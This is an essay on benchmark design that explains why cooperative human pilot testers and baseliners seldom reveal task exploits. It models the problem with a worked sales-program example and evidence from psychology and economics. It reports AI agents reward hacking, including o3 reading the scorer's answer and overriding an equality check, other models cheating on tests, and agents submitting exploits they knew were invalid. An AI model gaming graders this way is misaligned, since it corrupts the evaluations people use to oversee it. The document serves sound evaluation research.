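# Why cooperative pilot testers and human baselines fail to surface task exploits

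## Pilot testers, human baselines and task exploits

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and use other tools over many steps. Evaluators measure agents by setting them tasks, such as fixing a program or booking a flight. A benchmark is a collection of such tasks with a common scoring method. Before releasing a benchmark, its designers often ask people to try the tasks, partly to check whether the instructions make sense and partly to learn how hard the tasks are. These trials reveal many faults, but they are much worse at revealing task exploits, which are ways to get a task's score without doing the work that the designer wants to test.

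Exploits can make a measurement unreliable. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model had cheated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

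### The parts of a task

Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line work, has a typical layout. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of each task: a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computer system with the files and software for the job), a set of tests, and a reference solution that demonstrates one valid approach. The task's environment is the container and whatever else the agent can reach from it. The tests are the task's grader, the general name for the code, person or model that turns an attempt into a score.

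Suppose a designer wants to know whether an agent can take over and fix a small program that gives wrong results. The program reads a file of sales and prints a total for each shop. Refunds appear in the file in brackets, as accountants write them, but the program strips the brackets and adds each refund as if it were a sale. METR's *Specification*, part of a guide for people who write tasks, recommends writing down the purpose, the environment, the scoring and an outline of the steps before building anything. In the designer's outline, the agent runs the program, adds up one shop by hand, sees that the refunds cause the error, finds the line that strips the brackets, and changes it. This is the intended path, the kind of solution the designer has in mind.

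She then writes the instruction, which asks for a program that prints the right totals for any sales file in the same format. Her grader is a short script that runs the repaired program on the sales for March and compares the output with a list of correct totals. The script records a 1 if they match and a 0 otherwise. *Meta-Task* (2026) describes the same arrangement for automatically generated tasks, with a test script that writes the 1 or 0 to a reward file.

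Her first mistake is leaving the correct March totals, which she generated while building the container, in a build folder. Bercovich (2026) warns in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* that an agent can generally read anything the designer creates during the build. Her second mistake is keeping the checking script in a folder where the agent can change it. *Meta-Task* describes a layout in which the tests enter the container only after the agent has finished, which would have prevented the agent from changing the script.

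### Shortcuts, loopholes and exploits

A shortcut is any way of getting the score that is quicker than the intended one. A loophole is a feature of the task, its environment or its grader that makes an exploit possible. The leftover file of totals is a loophole, and printing its contents is an exploit. Many shortcuts use no loophole. Three attempts at the sales task show the difference.

One agent never looks for the error. It replaces the old program with a new ten-line one that reads bracketed amounts correctly and will also give the right totals for April and May. The designer may not have thought of this shortcut, but it isn't an exploit. She wanted to know whether the agent could get a failing program working, and a score of 1 is still good evidence that it can. If she had wanted to test whether agents can diagnose faults in unfamiliar code, the same shortcut would have been an exploit,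 because the agent diagnosed nothing. Whether a shortcut counts as an exploit therefore depends on the purpose of the task, and a designer who has never written that purpose down will have trouble deciding.

Another agent finds the file of March totals and changes the program so that it prints them. The agent scores 1, but the program is useless for any other month. A third agent leaves the program alone and edits the checking script to record a 1 whatever the program outputs. In both cases, the score is no longer evidence of the ability the designer wanted to measure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman define cheating by this loss of validity. They would class the copied totals as "solution contamination" and the edited script as "grader gaming".

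METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. o3's code searched the running scoring program for the correct answer, which that program had already computed, and returned it. On another occasion, o3 replaced the operation that checks whether two results are equal, so that any answer passed.

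Surprise is a poor guide to telling legitimate solutions from exploits, because both can be surprising. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of each. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move so odd that onlookers suspected an operator's error. The move was brilliant, and AlphaGo won the game, which was the whole aim. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners also surprised its makers, by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race, although the researchers had assumed the score would reflect finishing.

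An agent can also do a task well and still fail the grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking test in which the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. The grader marked it as a failure. This was not a task exploit, because the gap was in the airline's policy and not in the test. Anthropic recommends grading what an agent produces rather than the path it took, since agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. That is fair to the agent with the ten-line program, but a grader that checks only the printed totals cannot distinguish that program from the one that prints the leftover file.

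An agent can notice a loophole without exploiting it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) does not count reading the test code as reward hacking, but it does count some later actions, such as altering the tests or copying answers from a file directly into the solution, even if the submitted solution is correct. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly treat noticing a clue to the answer as innocent and deliberately opening the answer as cheating. They add that whether an agent may use the same reference material depends on the task. For example, it may consult an existing proof when a user just wants the theorem proved, but not when the user is assessing the agent's own mathematical ability.

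An exploit does not require intention either. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined τ-bench, a customer service test that includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the rules and refuse these requests. They found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Many loopholes are just as mundane. METR's *Desiderata* gives the example of a difficult forensic investigation that ends in a yes-or-no question, which an agent can guess. Making the answer a random string of ten characters fixes this.

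An AI system's use of a task exploit is usually called reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system learns to do whatever raises a numerical reward. METR points out that a model receives no reward during an evaluation, and that its behaviour there is evidence of habits it acquired in training. METR also counted as reward hacking runs in which o3 tried to read the answers to some programming problems when no answers were there, so the term can cover attempts that had no working exploit.

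How often current models cheat depends heavily on the test. Phan and colleagues, who plant opportunities to cheat in difficult assignments, report overall rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, while several other developers' models scored 10% or more.

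### Four jobs for a human tester

The designer of the sales task could ask people for help in four ways, and each answers its own question.

A pilot tester tries the task before release so that its faults can come out, and the question is whether anyone can do this as written. The first programmer she asks wants to know whether the totals should have two decimal places. The instruction is silent on the point and the grader is strict about it, so she adds a line. (Pilot runs need not involve people. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026) the pilot runs used AI agents, and these exposed shortcuts that the designers then closed.)

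A baseliner's attempt measures how well and how fast a person does a task. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), professionals worked in the same environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. About 460 attempts yielded 286 successful baselines, which provided the figures for how long the tasks take. In the sales task, a baseliner might contribute a score of 1 and a time of forty minutes.

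A validator checks whether a finished item is correct, often without solving it. For instance, the experts who assessed *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) read task descriptions, lists of available functions and scoring checkpoints, and rated them for realism and consistency. A validator of the sales task would confirm that the March totals are right, which doesn't require looking in the build folder.

An adversarial tester would probably look there early, because they are trying to find out whether someone can get the score without doing the work. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited five public benchmarks in *Terminal Wrench*, and AI agents instructed to attempt this kind of attack succeeded on more than 15% of the tasks.

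One person could do all four jobs, but not easily in one sitting, because the instructions conflict. For example, METR's *Quality Assurance* lists loopholes among the faults that a trial run should catch, but tells the tester to complete the task at a normal working pace. Someone who follows that instruction is a cooperative tester, meaning someone who tries to do what the designer evidently wants, not just what earns a good score. Pilot testers and baseliners are nearly always cooperative, and designers have good reason to want them to be.

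### What a clean trial is evidence for

A human trial is "clean" if a competent person finishes the task, gets the score and reports no trouble. A clean trial is good evidence that the task is clear and feasible, but weak evidence that it has no exploits.

The difference comes from what the tester would have done if the task had been faulty. If the sales file had been missing or the instruction unintelligible, a programmer would almost certainly have failed or complained, so a clean trial is strong evidence against those faults. If the March totals had been left in a build folder, a cooperative programmer would most likely have repaired the program and handed it in, just as if the folder had been empty.

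Suppose that 15% of new tasks contain an exploit, and that a tester has a 5% chance of revealing an exploit if there is one. A clean trial then lowers the probability that the task contains an exploit from 15% to about 14.4%. If the tester's chance were 80%, the same clean trial would lower the probability to 3.4%. How much a clean trial lowers the probability therefore depends mostly on how likely the tester is to reveal an existing exploit. There are reasons to think this chance is usually low for cooperative testers, but it is not zero, and a trial that does reveal an exploit is useful.

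Cooperative testing is still useful because it catches faults that would otherwise make capable agents fail. Anthropic describes several such faults. Some Terminal-Bench tasks asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked for it in one particular place. On CORE-Bench, another benchmark, a grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other problems and gave the model a less restrictive set-up. Some of METR's tasks instructed agents to reach a stated threshold when the grader required them to exceed it. A person who followed those instructions exactly would have failed and could then have reported the mismatch. An adversarial tester with no interest in the stated goal could have exceeded the threshold without noticing the error.

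## The conditions an exploit must meet before a tester reveals it

A programmer trying out the sales task can reveal the leftover March totals by telling the designer about them, or by using them if someone then recognises from the record what he did. Either way, he must first notice the exploit, which means both seeing the file and realising that using it would earn him the score.

A tester who notices the exploit can reveal it by using it or by telling the designer. To use it, he must choose it over the repair he knows the designer wants. He must also be able to carry it out, which is easy if he only needs to print a file and hard if he needs to alter a running program. Whoever reviews the attempt must then look behind the score of 1 and see that the program works only for March. Telling the designer takes one sentence, but the tester must think the exploit is worth mentioning.

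The case against relying on cooperative testers makes one claim about each step:

1. Testers often fail to notice an exploit, because they are busy with the intended work.
2. Most of those who notice it decline to use it.
3. Some who would use it lack the skill, speed or patience.
4. When a tester does use it, the record (often just a score and a time) may not show it.
5. Testers who notice an exploit rarely mention it unless someone asks.

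These claims don't all have to be true for an exploit to go unrevealed. Testers who noticed nothing would have nothing to report, even if asked. But if testers reliably reported the exploits they noticed, it would hardly matter that they declined to use them.

Software testing has a similar chain of conditions. Praphamontripong (2026) teaches in *Faults, Errors, Failures* that a tester observes a failure only if the test reaches the faulty code, the code puts the program into a wrong state, the wrong state carries through to the output, and the tester checks the part of the output that is wrong. For example, suppose a function should count the zeros in a list but skips the first entry. It correctly returns 1 for the list 4, 6, 0, even though the faulty line has run. Only a list that starts with a zero exposes the fault. Unlike a test input, a person can see a fault and decline to trigger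 it, or report it without ever triggering it.

### The chance that one tester reveals an exploit

Suppose that a task does contain an exploit, and let

- n be the chance that a tester notices it;
- u be the chance that a tester who has noticed it decides to use it;
- e be the chance that the tester then succeeds in using it;
- r be the chance that someone recognises a successful use in the record;
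- t be the chance that a tester who has noticed the exploit, and has not already given it away by using it, tells the designer.

Then

chance per tester = n × [u·e·r + (1 − u·e·r)·t]

The product u·e·r is the chance that a tester who has noticed the exploit reveals it by using it. The rest of the bracket covers the other testers who noticed it, who can reveal it only by telling someone.

The formula is simplified in a few ways. It uses the same t for a tester who declined the exploit and one who used it undetected, although someone who has just earned a bonus by copying the totals may prefer to keep quiet. It omits failed attempts, which a careful reviewer might also spot. It also omits accidents, where a tester can get the score without noticing anything odd, much as the agent that did nothing passed some of τ-bench's airline tasks.

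These invented numbers show how the formula behaves. One tester in five notices the exploit (n = 0.2). One in twenty of those decides to use it (u = 0.05), four in five of those who try succeed (e = 0.8), and a reviewer recognises half of the successes (r = 0.5). Nobody asks testers about exploits, and no tester volunteers anything (t = 0). Then u·e·r is 0.02, and each tester has a 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4%, chance of revealing the exploit. If ten testers work independently, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or about 4%.

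Now suppose the designer asks all ten testers afterwards whether they saw a way to get the score without repairing the program, and 60% of those who noticed one tell her. The bracket becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.608, which raises each tester's chance of revealing the exploit to about 12% and the chance that at least one of the ten reveals it to about 73%. If 15% of new tasks contain an exploit, as in the earlier calculation, ten trials that reveal none lower the probability that the task contains one to 14.5% without the question and to 4.6% with it.

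With these numbers, better reviewing would help much less than asking testers. A reviewer who recognised every successful use would raise the chance that the ten testers reveal the exploit from 4% to only 8%, because so few of them use it. Asking is also limited, because testers can't report what they never noticed. If one tester in fifty noticed the exploit instead of one in five, ten testers would reveal it only about 12% of the time, even when asked.

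Real values for these chances are hard to find, though there is some evidence about recognition from AI agents. METR looked for reward hacking in one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. Both methods found two of the cases, the transcript review alone found two more, and the score check alone found one. The score check would be useless on the sales task, because every success scores 1. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), a version of Terminal-Bench with planted exploits, also misses some hacks. It detects only the planted exploits, so it records an agent that beats the tests another way as not hacking, and the reported rates are lower bounds.

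The count of recognised uses can also mislead when the testers are human. METR knows of only one baseliner who cheated the way models do, although baseliners had money at stake. That count depends on n, u, e and r together, so it can't show which of them is small.

### Would more testers solve the problem?

If testers were independent, the designer could recruit more of them instead of asking a question afterwards. With the invented numbers, she would need about 324 testers to reach the 73% that she could get from ten by asking.

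Independence between testers is a strong assumption. It means that when one tester misses an exploit, the next is no more likely to miss it. An n of 0.2 could mean that one tester in five notices each exploit, which is compatible with independence. It could also mean that every tester notices the same fifth of the exploits and nobody notices the rest, perhaps because all the testers are programmers who have learned to leave build folders alone. The first tester is equally useful in both cases, but later testers find nothing new in the second. The table uses the same invented numbers and assumes that testers are asked the question.

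| Number of testers | Chance of revealing the exploit, independent noticing | Chance of revealing the exploit, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% |
| 10 | 73% | 20% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 20% |

Real testers presumably fall somewhere between the two columns. Software engineers have tested the assumption of independence in their own field, and it held up poorly. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program without conferring, and ran each version on a million test cases. Individually, the versions were very reliable. Based on their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on roughly 126 cases if their failures had been independent, but this happened on 1,255. About half of the faults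 involved more than one program. For instance, four of the programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is not true at limited precision. Even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that other versions shared.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) deals with how people look for mistakes rather than how they make them, which is closer to a tester's position. Let θ be the chance that one round of testing misses a particular fault. The chance that two separate rounds both miss it is θ². Averaged over all the faults, θ² is larger than the square of the average θ unless every fault is equally hard to find, and the difference is the variance of θ. Squaring the average miss rate therefore gives too optimistic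 an estimate of what repeated testing will catch. This is because a fault that the first tester missed is probably a hard one, so the second tester will probably miss it too.

In one experiment, students searched for eight planted faults in each of two railway-signalling programs. Thirty-six students ran tests and 27 read the code. In the second program, the average tester missed 49% of the faults. If testers missed faults independently, two testers would both miss 24% of them, but the actual miss rates implied 33%. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers. At those rates, ten testers would all miss it more often than not, while two code readers would both miss it about 2% of the time.

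Neither experiment involved task exploits, and the students' miss rates can't be used to estimate n for a benchmark. The reasoning about repetition still applies, because it requires only that some exploits are harder to notice than others, which we would expect.

Adding testers helps when chance mostly determines where each one looks. When testers share a blind spot, adding a different kind of tester helps more. In the railway experiment's second program, one tester plus one code reader left only 18% of the faults undetected, which was better than two of either. Littlewood and colleagues also proved a general version: if two methods are equally good when each is applied twice, applying each once beats applying either one twice. For the sales task, an eleventh programmer with the same instructions may add very little, while a security engineer told to ignore the repair may add a lot. As an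 example of a different method, BenchJack, the automated auditor in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), found simple exploits that worked on nearly every task in nine of ten agent benchmarks, mostly through flaws common to a whole benchmark. Every tester is exposed to such a flaw on every task, but extra testers don't help if none of them is looking for it.

### What thirty clean trials rule out

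Suppose thirty people try the sales task and nobody reveals an exploit. If each had a chance p of revealing one, the chance that nobody would is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. The result would be even less likely if p were higher. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of this limit. If an event never occurs in a series of trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, which is 10% for thirty trials.

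The rule is common in drug safety, where people can be tempted to call a drug harmless after an uneventful trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Detection matters just as much for a benchmark. The 10% is a limit on how often testers like these reveal an exploit to this designer, and they may use exploits more often than that. If the reviewer recognises only half of all successful uses, thirty unremarkable records are compatible with a rate of use of up to about 20%.

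The upper limit is also not a limit on the chance that the task has an exploit. In the invented example without the question, a tester reveals the exploit 0.4% of the time, so thirty trials all come out clean about 89% of the time, even though the March totals are in the build folder throughout. The designer would need about 750 clean trials to lower the upper limit to 0.4%. Even then, she would have learned only that people seldom reveal an exploit, as expected when they seldom notice or mention it.

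The limit also applies only to testers like those in the trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers can apply the rule to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If five of the thirty testers were security engineers, the designer has five clean trials by security engineers. The rule is too rough for so few trials, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 45% for people like them. She has no trials by AI agents. On *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents counted as reward hacking, and the agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. Those tasks are artificial, and the figure is not a forecast for the sales task, but it shows why a 10% limit from human trials can't serve as a limit for agents.

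### CoastRunners: which condition failed?

The boat race is a real but awkward case to test the formula on. CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent circled in the lagoon and scored more than any player could by completing the course normally, even though it kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

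DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps towards a goal, and points out that shaping rewards can change which strategy is best. A designer can avoid this by making the rewards cancel out. If a boat loses as many points for moving back as it earns for moving forward, it gains nothing by travelling in a loop. In CoastRunners, however, the targets reappeared and gave points again on every circuit.

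Clark and METR disagree about how relevant an old boat game is to present-day models. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025), who wrote the original post with Dario Amodei, sees no difference between the boat and a language model that optimises a confusing reward. METR sees a difference because the boat's agent did not know what its designers intended, so it could not have known that it was reward hacking, whereas current models often do know. The dispute makes little difference to the human side of the comparison. People played a game with a large loophole, and the published comparison gives no sign that any of them revealed it.

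Any of the conditions could have failed. The players may not have noticed the exploit, since the lagoon was isolated and someone heading for the finish might never have seen a target reappear. They may have noticed it and preferred to race, because that is the purpose of the game. They may have tried circling and found the timing too hard, because the agent reached each target just as it reappeared, and a less skilled player could have scored less by circling than by racing. One of them may even have circled successfully without anyone recognising it, since averaging can hide a few high scores. And a player who saw the possibility may have had no reason to mention it.

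All of these accounts are consistent with humans scoring lower on average than the agent. OpenAI thought the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, which suggests that players never considered circling or didn't want to. That is plausible, but OpenAI offered it as a reason for training agents on human demonstrations, not as a finding about the people whose scores it reported. People's demonstrations would be useful to an agent because they race, but a tester who only races is unlikely to show that circling scores higher.

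OpenAI could have learned a little more from individual scores than from the average. Circling could outscore any normal finish, so a score higher than the best possible race could earn would have been strong evidence that someone had used the exploit or something like it. A low score could still have come from either a bad race or a failed attempt at circling.

Recordings would have helped more, and OpenAI could have made them. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) introduced the platform on which the company trained its agents, and that platform could record human play by saving the traffic between the player and the game. A recording would show whether anyone turned into the lagoon, how long they stayed and whether they kept missing the targets, which would distinguish failed or unrecognised attempts from no attempt. But it would not distinguish a player who saw a target return and carried on racing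 from one who never saw it, so someone would also have had to ask the players.

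## Noticing a shortcut and choosing not to use it

A tester who notices an exploit may still choose not to use it. In the invented example, only one in twenty of the testers who noticed the March totals decided to use them. The best evidence on the real figure comes from studies in psychology and economics of how people treat requests and rules they would gain by evading.

### What an instruction asks for

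Listeners usually look beyond the literal meaning of what they hear. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that a listener assumes the speaker is trying to say something useful, and uses that assumption to work out what she means. He called this the cooperative principle and divided it into maxims. *Understanding violations of Gricean maxims in preschoolers and adults* summarises them as requirements to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, to be truthful, to be relevant, and to be brief and clear.

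Suppose the first draft of the designer's instruction for the sales task had said, "Make the program print the correct March total for each shop." Read literally, this permits a program that prints a stored list of totals. Few programmers would take it that way, because the designer had no need to mention a program if she only wanted some numbers. She didn't add "by calculating them from the sales file", but a reader who expects her to say only what she needs to will conclude that she thought this was obvious.

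Many testers will do this so quickly that they never notice the literal reading. Others notice both readings and have to choose one.

The designer's stricter final instruction requires the right totals for any sales file in the same format, so copying the March totals goes against her words as well as her intentions, though it still passes the grader. A tester can therefore defy her either by interpreting her words in a way she didn't mean or by ignoring them. Psychologists have studied how people deliberately misinterpret requests, mostly in families, and economists have studied how many people ignore a clear rule when following it costs them money.

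### Why people twist a request

Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, use "loophole" more narrowly than AI evaluators do. They mean an unintended reading of a request that someone deliberately acts on. In one of their examples, a mother tells her daughter she doesn't want to see anything on the floor, and the girl piles her toys on the bed.

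In a survey, 260 American parents reported on 425 children aged 3 to 18. According to the parents, 60% of the children exploited loopholes or had done so in the past, usually starting at five or six and tapering off at nine or ten. One parent told a child to do some reading, and the child read a single sentence. Parents' memories are imperfect, but if the survey is even roughly right, most people can find unintended readings of instructions as children, years before they could work as software testers.

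Bridgers and colleagues then asked 55 adults to read stories in which a child obeyed a parent, refused, or exploited a loophole, and to rate the consequences from 0 to 3. The adults expected a loophole to cause 0.65 points less trouble than refusal and to amuse the parent more. In a pilot study, 20 children aged four to ten also thought a loophole would cause less trouble than refusal.

People still expect a loophole to cause most of the trouble that refusal would. *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison, in which 360 adults read stories about adults and rated the expected trouble from 0 to 10. In one everyday story, a man stops bouncing a ball in the kitchen and starts bouncing it in the living room. Across the everyday stories, participants expected a loophole to cause 4.3 points more trouble than compliance and 1.1 points less than refusal,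 so it avoided only about a fifth of the trouble that refusal would have caused. In stories about moral wrongs, such as a thief who returns one parcel and takes another, the researchers could not detect any reduction in trouble compared with refusal. A tester who thinks of copying the totals as cheating would presumably expect no reduction either.

Bridgers and colleagues argue that people exploit loopholes when their goals conflict with the requester's and refusing openly would have bad consequences for them. The group's 2025 paper, *Loopholes*, gives an example from 1917, when officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a workers' march. The Cossacks lined up their horses across the road, then stayed still while the marchers ducked underneath. In the paper's experiments, adults predicted that people would be most likely to exploit loopholes under these two conditions. Loopholes were also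 most common between equals and from subordinates towards superiors. *Learning Loopholes*, which covers four studies with 733 participants, reports that children also expect more loopholes when goals conflict. Predictions about other people are weaker evidence than observed behaviour, but these predictions fit the account.

In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Children and Large Language Models*, Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) gave similar stories to children and to language models of the GPT-3 generation. Most of the larger models judged the trouble caused by compliance, loopholes and refusal much as children did, but they were worse than the children at inventing loopholes. Sixty children aged five to nine made 357 suggestions, 45% of them loopholes. The best models did about as well as the five-year-olds.

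In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a stock of objects and told them to keep as many as possible while complying with a user who asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials, although it answered correctly, in a separate question, that the user wanted more than one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally gave more. The set-up met both conditions in the human account, because the model had a conflicting goal and was told not to refuse.

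An earlier workshop paper by Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues, also called *Loopholes*, proposes that the listener first works out what the speaker wants. If providing it would turn out badly for the listener, this can trigger a "loophole search", in which they go back over the possible readings and give more weight to the useful ones. The researchers presented this mechanism as a plan for a computational model and had not yet tested it.

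Suppose the designer pays a programmer by the hour to try the sales task. Copying the totals would earn him no more than repairing the program, and he would earn less if he finished early. Refusing the job would cost him his fee, but he has no wish to refuse. His goals match the designer's, so on this account he has no reason to search for a loophole or to use one he comes across. This extrapolates from parents, children and short stories to paid professionals. The extrapolation seems safe, because it assumes only that people seldom go out of their way to evade a request they are happy to meet. A fixed fee would weaken it a little, since finishing early would then save him time.

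### The tester who wants the study to succeed

Testers may also want to help. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that people in experiments try to be "good subjects" by behaving in whatever way will make the experiment a success. They work out how from its demand characteristics, the cues that convey what the experimenter expects to find. These include rumours about the research, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the experimenter expects a change.

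Orne gave examples of how far people will go to comply with an experimenter. Acquaintances who were asked to do five push-ups as a favour tended to ask why, whereas others who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked where they should do them. In another trial, the experimenter gave each subject about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, and left, promising to return eventually. The experimenter gave up before the subjects did, after five and a half hours. Even subjects who had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces tended to persist for several hours, and they said afterwards that they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar. The groups contained only three or four people, and Orne called the work highly informal.

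Later experiments had more mixed results. In *The good-subject effect*, an accomplice of the researchers told 100 participants what the study was supposed to show. The participants tended to confirm it, although this depended on their attitudes to the experiment or the experimenter.

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, found much less willingness to oblige when participants were making choices about money. They told some of their 236 students that choosing a higher amount than usual would be a favour to the researchers, and told others the same about a lower amount. In one task, the students said what they would pay for a 90% chance of winning $10. The average across all the students was $6.33, and those whom the researchers had asked to go higher offered $6.11. Participants recruited online also responded only slightly to such requests.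 (The researchers acknowledge that an earlier online study, with small stakes, had found substantial effects.)

These results may differ because the wish to help is strong enough to keep people at a dull job but often too weak to change what they do with their money. That would be enough for the programmer on an hourly rate, who loses nothing by doing the repair, but might not be for a baseliner with a bonus at stake.

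A good subject's behaviour also depends on what he thinks the study is for. If he believes the designer wants to know how long the repair takes, he will see that copying the totals would ruin her measurement. If she told him she wanted to know whether anyone could get the score dishonestly, he would help by looking through the build folder. Cooperative testers leave an exploit alone partly because the designer has asked them to, often without realising it.

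### How many people break a rule for money

People do cheat in paid experiments, which is a serious objection to assuming that testers reliably cooperate. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) measured how many people would break a rule when they had every material reason to. Participants moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait for the green light, but also explained that moving as fast as possible would earn the most. Waiting cost participants about 50–60% of their money. They were alone and anonymous, and breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty.

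Of 4,970 people who did the task in this form, 30% broke the rule. Another 2,762 first had to answer questions about how the payments worked, and 42% of them broke it. The questions probably made them more aware of the money.

This design is unusually helpful for thinking about testers because every participant had read about the quicker route, could take it with a click, and left a complete record if they did. In the formula for revealing an exploit, n, e and r were all close to 1, so the share of rule-breakers is nearly a direct measurement of u for this task. That share is six to eight times the one in twenty assumed in the invented example.

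If u is 42% in that example and nothing else changes, the chance that ten testers reveal the exploit without being asked rises from 4% to about 29%. The designer would still miss it more than two-thirds of the time, because most testers never notice the file and the reviewer overlooks half the successful uses. A high rate of cheating would therefore weaken the claim that testers decline exploits, but an ordinary trial would still not be a good way to find them.

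For testers, u could be lower or higher than 42%. It could be lower because copying the totals spoils something the designer is paying for, while driving a circle through a pretend red light harms no one. When Gächter and colleagues made rule-breaking cancel a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, compliance rose from 55% to 61%. They also cite research on honesty in which people who could have lied for money gave up about 75% of the possible gain. METR's single known case of a cheating baseliner is also compatible with a low u. But u could be higher because most participants in the red-light experiments were online workers playing for small sums, and a professional's bonus might be more tempting.

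Anonymity appeared to matter little. The researchers repeated the task with 103 students in a university laboratory, where the experimenter knew who they were, and 60% waited for the green light, close to the 58% who waited online after answering the same questions. The student sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. A 10% chance of losing all the money as a penalty left compliance almost unchanged at 62%, but a 90% chance raised it to 78%.

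Other people's opinions had a clearer influence. Participants said what they would do depending on how many others disapproved of breaking the rule. Compliance was 35% when at most a fifth disapproved and 56% when more than four-fifths did. Promising anonymity might therefore do little to encourage testers to use exploits. It might help more to make the bonus prominent or to let testers know that their colleagues see nothing wrong with taking the shortcut.

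### Testers who are hard to classify

A tester who earns a bonus for a score of 1 may want both to help the designer and to get the money. His goals then partly conflict with hers, and Bridgers and colleagues would expect people in that situation to look for a way round a request. If the traffic-light results are any guide, most such testers would still repair the program, but a large minority would not. This is still very different from adversarial testing, because nobody has told the testers to look for an exploit and an honest repair also earns the bonus. The bonus just makes some of them willing to use an exploit they happen to see.

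Another tester might copy the totals because he sincerely thinks it is allowed. Programmers look things up in files all the time, and the instruction doesn't mention the build folder. He means to cooperate, but his attempt still contains the exploit. He may well mention it, since he has nothing to hide. However, he is hard to distinguish from someone who merely finds the belief convenient.

Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, show how common the second kind of person may be. They changed the traffic-light task so that the light turned yellow for three seconds before it turned green. The rule still said to wait for green, and participants saw the sequence of colours in the instructions. Compliance fell from 58% to 39%. The share of people who moved on red did not change, so the whole drop came from people who moved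 on yellow. It seems that about a fifth of the participants would have followed a clear rule but took advantage of an unclear situation.

When pilot testers ask questions, the designer makes her instruction clearer, as she should. But each clarification also removes an excuse that might have led a later tester to use the exploit. The file of totals is still in the build folder, and the BAITBENCH results suggest that an AI agent may not need an excuse to use it.

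Fear of losing the work can push a tester toward a shortcut or away from it. A freelance programmer who can do the repair has good reason to do it honestly, because the designer might stop hiring him if she found copied totals in his program. The results on penalties suggest that this risk will deter him mainly if he thinks she is likely to find out.

A programmer who has spent five hours failing to find the fault, and who thinks he will lose his next contract if he scores 0, badly wants a score he can't earn honestly and feels unable to admit defeat. He resembles the Cossacks more than the good subject, and the March totals would solve his problem. The designer could relieve the pressure by promising to pay for honest failures and to keep hiring people who report them. This would be fairer to him and give her better data on the task's difficulty, but it would also make him less likely to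 use the file and so reveal that it was there.

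## How knowing a task's purpose narrows what testers notice

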